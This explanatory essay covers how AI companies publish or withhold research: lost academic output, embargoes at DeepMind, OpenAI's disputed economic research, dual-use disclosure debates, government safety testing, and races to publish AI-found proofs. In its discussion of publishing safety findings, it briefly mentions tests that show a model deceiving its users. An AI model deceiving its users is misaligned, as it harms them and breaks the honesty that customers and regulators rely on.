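Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that the public loses about 1,050 AI papers and 1,978 papers in other areas of computer science each year because researchers choose the six companies over academic posts. They warn that the estimate could be too high or too low. Researchers hoping for a company job may publish unusually fast beforehand, which would exaggerate the later fall. But before they were hired, the researchers who joined the companies were also increasing their output faster than those who went on to academic posts. If that growth would have continued at a university, the true loss is larger.

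The calculation also wrongly treats every researcher who joins a company as a lost academic. Universities have a limited number of tenure-track posts, so when one candidate goes to Google, the university usually hires someone else, who also writes papers. The total loss is then the difference between what the two would have published, which is probably well below the estimate.

Paper counts also don't measure how useful the papers are. Researchers who joined the six companies became about 10 percentage points less likely to publish anything that others cited within three years. They also wrote fewer highly cited papers outside AI, but they became more likely to write AI papers that ranked in the top tenth by citations. Their employers may allow only the most important work to be published, or the extra computing power may let them do experiments that nobody else can.

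Within AI, the fall was largest in computer vision and general AI research, and smallest in natural language processing, the field that produced today's chatbots. Miserocchi and colleagues suspect that the broad decline comes mainly from companies keeping results to themselves. They think companies' computing power and data may have drawn effort towards language research and offset some of the loss there. They present this as speculation, since they cannot see the companies' unpublished research.

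They are more concerned about the declines in robotics and computer security. Researchers in these fields help check whether machines and software are safe, and those who join the companies that make these products can no longer check them independently.

### Companies that hardly publish

In a preprint posted in July 2026, the Stanford researcher John Ioannidis and colleagues examined how much whole companies publish, which figures for individual researchers do not show. Ioannidis studies how scientists do research. In 2015 he was the first to question publicly why Theranos, a blood-testing start-up that turned out to be a fraud, had no peer-reviewed studies.

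As Zhao (2026) reported in *Science*, Ioannidis and colleagues identified 317 private AI companies that had been worth more than $1 billion at some time between 1998 and 2025. They searched for papers and preprints with a company researcher as first or last author, the positions that usually go to the people who did most of the work or led it. More than half of the companies had none. The rest had a total of 2,077, and in 2025 the 317 companies together produced about one in every thousand AI papers.

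The most active 5 per cent of companies received more than 90 per cent of the citations. OpenAI alone received almost 40 per cent, but only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had written five or more qualifying papers. Chinese companies consistently published more than American ones.

The one-in-a-thousand figure greatly understates what industry publishes, because the study covers only start-ups. It leaves out Google and Meta, which are publicly traded and employ many of the researchers in the other two studies. Also, not every AI start-up is a research organisation, and one that sells software built on another company's model may have no findings to publish.

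The study also leaves out the blog posts and technical reports in which many AI companies now announce their work. Zhao quotes Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, who thinks that where a company publishes matters less than whether it releases enough code, data or model weights for others to check and build on the work. (Weights are the numbers that determine how a model responds.) By that standard, a blog post counts as disclosure if it comes with working code, but not if it gives only test scores.

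The Foundation Model Transparency Index comes closer to measuring this, because it scores AI developers on the information they release about their models, whether or not it appears in a paper. *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), an article from Stanford's AI institute (HAI) on the index's 2025 edition, reported that the industry was withholding key information.

AI companies may have less reason to disclose their research than drug companies, which also spend heavily on it. Nur Ahmed, who studies the AI industry at the University of Arkansas, told Zhao that drug companies can publish a discovery and still protect it with a patent, whereas AI companies have learned that they gain little by disclosing technical advances. Google patented parts of the transformer, but Mohamed Abdalla, an AI ethicist at the University of Alberta, doubts that anyone pays Google for it. If AI companies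 cannot charge others for using their patented methods, they have a stronger reason to keep methods secret, and the sharp rise in patenting among researchers who move to industry is weak evidence of how their employers make money.

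## What AI companies should publish: profit, danger and credit

When OpenAI released the language model GPT-4 in March 2023, its technical report gave test scores but left out the model's size, training data, computing power and training method. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. Secrecy for profit deprives society of the use of a finding, by Arrow's argument, but keeping a dangerous finding secret may protect everyone. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge at the time that safety was not yet as salient a reason as competition, though he expected that to change.

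### How companies narrowed what they publish

OpenAI had been far more open three years earlier, when its GPT-3 paper gave the model's size and the mix of texts it was trained on. Google DeepMind later tightened its publication rules. The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) cites a Financial Times report, based on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, that stricter vetting had made it harder to publish. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes a passage of that report describing a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. According to the passage, researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing, and one researcher could not imagine the company releasing the transformer papers today.

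An embargo is a compromise between the company's interest and the researcher's. If a rival has a 10 per cent chance of publishing the same result in any month, a researcher who waits six months has a 53 per cent chance (0.9 to the power of 6) of still being first. The delay gives the company a head start of up to half a year but reduces the researcher's expected credit by almost half.

DeepMind told the Financial Times that it remained committed to advancing AI research and that its new policies preserved its teams' ability to publish. An embargo is compatible with that statement, since a delayed paper still comes out. Google has since also changed what DeepMind's researchers work on. PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team* summarises a Financial Times report of July 2026 that most of the researchers who wrote the original papers on AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting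 protein structures, had moved to other work within the previous year.

Competition explains much less of a dispute over OpenAI's economic research. In December 2025, Wired reported that OpenAI had grown guarded about publishing research on the harm AI might do to the economy. Four anonymous sources told Wired that this had contributed to at least two departures, according to the excerpt in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* reports that one of those who left, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a farewell message that the team risked becoming a "de facto advocacy arm".

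A finding about lost jobs would not help a rival build a better chatbot, but it could reduce public goodwill toward OpenAI. Unlike an ordinary rent, the gain from keeping it secret would come from keeping the public uninformed. Rivals would share that gain because the finding would reflect on their products too, so competition gives AI companies little reason to publish it.

OpenAI rejected the criticism. After Cunningham left, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote in a memo that the company should build solutions as well as identify problems, according to Particle.news's *OpenAI Faces Scrutiny Over Economic Research as Departures Highlight Publishing Limits*. Briefly's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* quotes a company statement that the team's "rigorous analysis" covers both disruption and benefits.

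OpenAI has published more on the subject in 2026. In *The AI jobs transition framework*, it promised to share data on economic changes widely. According to Morningstar's *Even OpenAI's top economist thinks the AI job apocalypse is overstated*, the study put 18 per cent of US jobs at relatively higher risk in the near term, but found that even these were more likely to be reorganised or to expand than to be lost outright. OpenAI also lists university economists in residence and a new programme for independent research. These are real changes, but a fairly reassuring study is weak evidence against the complaint about unwelcome results. It would be stronger evidence if the visiting economists could publish unwelcome results without the company's approval.

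### When wider use does harm

Arrow's case for free disclosure assumes that society gains whenever one more person uses a finding. That is true of a heat-resistant metal, but a criminal could use a method for breaking into hospital computers. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe argued that the effect of publishing depends on whether attackers would have found the method anyway and whether defenders can act on it. Security researchers tell a software company about a flaw before they publish it because the company can usually fix it and send out the repair, but there is no similar repair for people's willingness to believe a convincing forgery.

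Even a brief hint can now be dangerous. Willison (2026), a software developer, reports Anil Madhavapeddy's observation that anyone who hears a rumour of a bug can set AI agents to look for it. The transistor's inventors faced a milder version of this problem.

OpenAI tried to manage such risks with GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time. In February 2019 it published a paper and a small version of the model, but held back the largest for fear that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. It watched for misuse as it released larger versions in May and August, and had seen no strong evidence of any by the time it released the full model in November. In a survey by researchers at Cornell, people rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, barely above the 6.72 for the version released in August.

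Critics could say the danger had been imaginary, and OpenAI could say its caution had done little harm. The absence of misuse fits both views. The episode shows that a company can hold something back only briefly when others are close to matching it. Two graduate students had built and released their own version of the full model in August, using about $50,000 worth of computing.

Publishing some findings could do harm by speeding up a race between AI companies, even if the findings help no attacker. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom thought openness mostly beneficial in the short term, but worried about the period when companies are close to building very advanced AI. Suppose the leading company is a year ahead and needs six months to make its system safe. It can do that work and still finish first. If published methods have cut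 its lead to two months, it can finish first only by cutting the safety work short.

Bostrom therefore distinguished between kinds of openness. Publishing source code, scientific advances and possibly information about capabilities could tighten the race, but openness about safety methods and a developer's goals seemed good in both the short and the long term. His argument depends on the leader spending its lead on safety, which secrecy does not guarantee, and being someone others would want to win.

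The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies and universities, recommended new review procedures in *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021). The report asked researchers to disclose more about the possible consequences of their work and to make discussing them standard practice. It recommended that research leaders review risks earlier and commend staff who point them out, and that conferences consider consequences in peer review and set up a separate process for risky papers. Early review makes sense under the priority rule, because researchers with a finished paper risk losing credit each month they wait. Commending staff who spot risks also addresses a gap in the rule, which gives no credit for wisely withholding a paper. But the recommendations don't specify which findings to withhold, and a conference can't stop a company from publishing on its own website.

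Supporters of openness have a good reply to many claims of danger. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued that what matters is marginal risk, the harm a release adds to what people could already do with search engines and existing models. They found that most studies of misuse had not measured it. On this view, withholding GPT-2 made little sense once the students' copy was out. Openness also lets outsiders find faults and keeps a few companies from controlling the technology. The marginal-risk argument is weakest for a model that can do something no available tool can, since all of its risk is then marginal. Even then, the case for a short delay to let defenders prepare is stronger than the case for permanent secrecy.

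By 2026 much of the argument had moved from whether companies should publish their methods to whether outsiders can check that their models are safe. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) complains that the public had only OpenAI's word that a new model was safe to release. Government institutes in Britain and the United States test models before release, but they could not verify that this one was safe, and no company has to heed them. The article adds that nothing would stop Anthropic from doing the same. Safety reports can also come late. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) describes a protest by 60 British politicians over a delayed report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google said it was meeting its public commitments.

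An outsider could tell a safety reason from a commercial one by how a company behaves, since the two should lead to different behavior. A company worried about misuse can say what would make release acceptable, and then release, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. DeepMind's reported embargo applies to "strategic" papers and ends after six months, which looks commercial. A company worried about misuse can also show the details in confidence to government testers, who sell no rival product. Safety would not explain hiding an embarrassing result, as DeepMind did if one employee's account to the Financial Times is accurate. The employee said the company had blocked a paper showing its Gemini model to be less capable or less safe than rivals.

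These signs are least helpful for training methods, because the same method can be useful to both competitors and attackers. OpenAI's two reasons for withholding GPT-4's details may both have been sincere, but outsiders could not tell how much each one mattered.

There is a good case for treating safety findings differently and publishing them by default. Customers and regulators need to know when a test shows that a model deceives its users, and the result gives competitors little to copy. A method that makes models safer does more good when rivals use it too. But the label "safety" is too broad to settle every case. Training models on human feedback began partly as safety research and then helped make chatbots commercially successful. A report on how to defeat a model's safeguards contains instructions for an attacker. A sensible rule would require companies to publish failures and remedies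 promptly, but let them withhold working attacks for a short time until the developer has fixed the flaw.

### Racing to publish proofs

Companies have become more guarded about how they build models, but they have raced to publish the models' discoveries. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), released on 8 September, presents a proof that the equations describing fluid motion can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. The problem was one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million each.

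OpenAI began work on 1 September, after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two of these problems. The rumour was about Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with him in a private capacity. They had spent most of a year on related equations, using models from both companies. OpenAI's system found its proof in about 88 hours, and the successful group had about 10,000 AI agents working at once. Converting the proof to Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, took another 17 hours.

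Buckmaster and Alpöge had wanted to write up their results properly, but published shortly before midnight on 7 September because OpenAI had heard about them. OpenAI made its announcement 12 hours later. Buckmaster said one of their papers "can only be described as AI slop", according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. Merton described this kind of haste, and Hill and Stein measured it in structural biology.

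OpenAI recognised the pair's priority on the forced Euler equations, a version of the problem without viscosity. Scientific American reported that OpenAI denied all allegations about the proof's origins. The company said that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before it was public, and that the proofs differed significantly. It could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, but thought this unlikely. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raised the wider question of whether scientists can safely use these tools on unpublished work. A company that sells research tools and competes with its customers is in an awkward position even if it never looks at their files.

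Two months later the companies raced again. Aaronson (2026) reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP on 23 November and OpenAI released its own later that day. The papers appeared about four hours apart, according to *两大AI公司同日公布"VP≠VNP"问题证明* (张, 2026). The result shows that the permanent, a quantity computed from a table of numbers, cannot be calculated with a reasonably small number of additions and multiplications.

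The timing looks like a textbook case of multiple discovery, but the four-hour gap alone doesn't establish independence, because an AI system might be able to rework a published proof in that time. The difference between the results is better evidence. Anthropic proved that the number of steps must grow at least as fast as exp(c(log n)^(4/3)), where n is the size of the table and c is a constant. OpenAI proved only the weaker bound exp(c(log n)^(5/4)), and someone copying the stronger proof would have had little reason to finish with a weaker result.

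AI companies can gain more from publishing a theorem than from keeping it secret. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost of the Navier–Stokes effort at several million dollars, more than the prize, which the company did not intend to claim. Its stated goal was to report on the progress of its models. The theorem served as an advertisement, as a patent sometimes does. In the earlier rule for publishing now or waiting, the monthly value of secrecy, R, is close to zero for a theorem that nobody would pay to use, but enormous for the model that found the proof. The credit for the theorem, C, is large because a famous proof impresses customers, investors and recruits, and the chance h that a rival publishes it first is high.

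So these companies do seem to value credit more than secrecy, but only for the theorem. OpenAI disclosed the number of agents, how it steered them and that they produced about 130 billion tokens (short pieces of text) on Navier–Stokes. It said the model was much more capable than GPT-6 Astra but did not explain how it had built it. Mathematicians can check and use the proof without that explanation, but they cannot repeat the search that produced it. By Dasgupta and David's test, the company therefore treats its proofs as open science and its models as proprietary technology.

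### Who deserves the credit

A company can also try to claim credit before it discloses anything. OpenAI announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, published on 21 September, that its model had resolved more than 100 open problems, but it did not yet release the proofs. An independent group of nine mathematicians advised it on how to release them. Hairer (2026) stressed in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that members took no payment from AI companies.

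AGMAI drew on more than 600 replies from mathematicians for its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), which asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders cannot use. If companies continue, it asks them to cite the origins of the ideas, even when the model has rediscovered them, and to publish the model's name, prompts, time and estimated cost. It also asks them to report how many comparable problems the model failed to solve. Without that number, readers see only the successes and cannot judge how capable the model is.

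OpenAI followed part of this advice in its release of 6 October. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes ten summaries of the model's reasoning, estimates of computing use and statistics on the problems attempted. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. The group had asked for a repository that no AI company controlled, but OpenAI put the papers in its own GitHub repository. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on OpenAI's October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) called the release of over 700 files "not a demonstration of scholarship, but a demonstration of power".

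Disputes over credit for earlier human work are harder to settle than disputes over dates. Quanta Magazine reported that both teams in the Navier–Stokes contest relied heavily on a strategy that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed over several years. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, called them the heroes of the story. The priority rule gives most of the credit to whoever completes the last step, and AI has made last steps much faster. If AI also makes them cheap, more of the credit should go to the people who find promising approaches.

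The physicists and mathematicians who reviewed OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists similarly found that the company had not properly credited the earlier work its construction rests on (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*). They also had to devise stronger tests to confirm that the theorem was the one announced, and the proof passed them. They held the material back while they checked it, and from that experience came to think that a short, fixed delay is useful. But they decided that a group like theirs should not set such a policy for itself, so they released the rest of the material, marked as unassessed, while physicists discuss the matter.

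Credit is even harder to settle when the earlier work is unpublished. Suppose a biology lab discusses its results with a company's model, and the company later announces the same finding. If the company didn't train the model on users' conversations or let its own biologists read them, the two groups probably made the finding independently. But outsiders couldn't confirm this without seeing the company's internal records.

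### Will researchers stop sharing problems?

In response to the Navier–Stokes episode, the mathematician Terence Tao warned that a mere rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a huge AI effort to solve it before the original project has matured (quoted in Willison, 2026). Researchers may then stop sharing promising directions, which would reverse centuries of open science. Tao also described good open problems as a resource that AI is mining faster than it can be renewed.

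A mathematician who described a promising approach at a conference used to risk a rival spending a year on it, and in return got advice and perhaps a collaborator. If a company can finish the work in four days, the advice comes too late, so mathematicians have an incentive to keep their approaches private. Hill and Stein found that structural biologists greatly overestimated their risk of being scooped, but their data end in 2017, and mathematicians can take little reassurance from them now.

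Sharing a question can also lead several people to the same answer at once. Scientific American describes two groups of researchers who submitted proofs of the same result on the same day, both crediting OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra with the core ideas. Members of both groups had heard the question at the same institute earlier that month. They answered it quickly, as Polanyi would have hoped, but largely duplicated each other's work.

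Tao's warning is a prediction, and these episodes do not show that researchers in general have started hiding their problems. Mathematicians could borrow one protection from structural biology by depositing dated drafts in a confidential archive run by someone other than an AI company. That would help them prove what they had found and when, but it would not protect an unfinished idea from a company that heard about it and finished the proof first.
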